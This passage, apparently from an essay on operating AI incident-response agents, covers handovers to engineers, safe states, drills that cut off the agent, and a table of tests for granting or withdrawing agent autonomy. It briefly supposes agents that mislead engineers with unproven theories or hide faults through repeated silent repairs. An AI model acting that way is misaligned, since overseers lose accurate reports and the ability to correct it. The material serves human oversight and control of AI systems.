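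When the engineer is called, Google's AI Operator posts its full investigation history so that they do not have to start again. Another Google tool, AI Alert, may suit a tired engineer better. It has about two minutes to collect recent changes, related anomalies and similar past incidents, and it focuses on facts that the engineer can check through links to the original data. A handover in this style that also keeps the agent's theory separate and marks it as unproven should be less likely to mislead.

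If nobody answers, the control system should put the service into the safest available state. For a web service, this could mean blocking further changes, undoing the last unverified change and responding to requests with stored data. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight has to be stabilised. For failures that unfold within seconds, she writes that designers need a reliable automatic response and should not build the process without one if the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

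Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. If a program leaks memory, an agent might restart it every night, and customers would notice nothing until the leak became too fast for the restarts to help. Bainbridge therefore argues that automatic systems should fail obviously. An operator could set up an alert that calls a person when the agent makes the same repair three times in a week, even if every repair worked.

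Drills without AI test both the people and the equipment. In the example, a rota of eight engineers would handle 2.5 incidents each a year without an agent. If the agent resolved 64.3% of them and escalated the rest, each engineer would handle fewer than one a year. A monthly drill would give each of them 12 chances a year to practise. In some drills, the organisers should cut off the agent's model or credentials without warning and check whether the page arrives. Palcuie's team already gets this practice because it has to repair Claude when Claude is down.

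Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that is impractical. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she recommends teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses. Feedback may also help. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had performed, though practice alone could explain the improvement. The savings from a successful agent have to pay for some of this training, because operators learn less from real incidents as the agent gets better at handling them.

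### Raising and lowering an agent's authority

Google starts its agents at L2 and raises them to L3 or L4 for particular kinds of incidents once they perform consistently well against expert-verified answers. Zhao and colleagues similarly recommend testing agents first on replays of past incidents, then in isolated test systems, then on live incidents without write access, and finally in a small live trial with reversible actions. They also want each review to establish which data supports the agent's claims, which tools change the system, how the agent expresses doubt, and what confirms a recovery or triggers a rollback.

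The table applies these ideas to Google's levels and adds the move to having nobody on call, which Google's scale does not include. The specific tests are suggestions based on the failures and calculations above.

| Increase | Evidence needed first | What should reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| To L1, investigating | It finds the relevant evidence in past incidents | Engineers accept its diagnoses without checking them |
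| To L2, acting with approval | Its proposals hold up in a live trial without write access, and engineers have tested how to undo each action | Engineers reject or undo more of its actions |
| To L3, acting alone on one kind of incident | For a claim of 99% success, 299 correct decisions in a row, followed by a small live trial | An action outside its limits, or a change of model, tools or telemetry |
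| To L4, managing whole incidents | Controlled trials in production that include overlapping faults and failed first repairs | Incidents that return, or new faults that its repairs caused |
| To having nobody on call | A measured share of failures it recognises, and a safe state that works when the agent is down | A silent failure that lasts until morning |

Approvals at L2 are weak evidence for moving to L3, because reviewers may approve almost everything whether or not the agent is right. Engineers who did not see the agent's proposal should therefore judge a sample of incidents. The operator could also test the reviewers by occasionally showing them a harmless fake request, as Anthropic did in its study. Bainbridge cautions against artificially increasing the computer's failure rate, because its human operators would stop trusting it, so such tests should be rare and the organisers should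 reveal them afterwards.

It is statistically hard to tell when to reverse an increase in an agent's permissions. Suppose an operator withdraws L3 permission after four failures in 100 actions. An agent that still failed 1% of the time would lose its permission by chance in about 2% of 100-action periods. If its failure rate rose to 5%, the operator would detect the change within 100 actions about 74% of the time. But at 20 actions a year, collecting 100 would take five years. For rare incidents, the operator has to act on earlier signs, such as a new model or missing telemetry, and treat a single serious failure as enough reason to withdraw permission.

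Zhao and colleagues describe greater autonomy as a reversible decision and would return an agent to a trial without write access when its tools or data change materially. This is easy if the company still has on-call engineers who regularly do the work. A company that no longer has an on-call rota can quickly withdraw the agent's permissions, but it may need months to hire and train people to take over.
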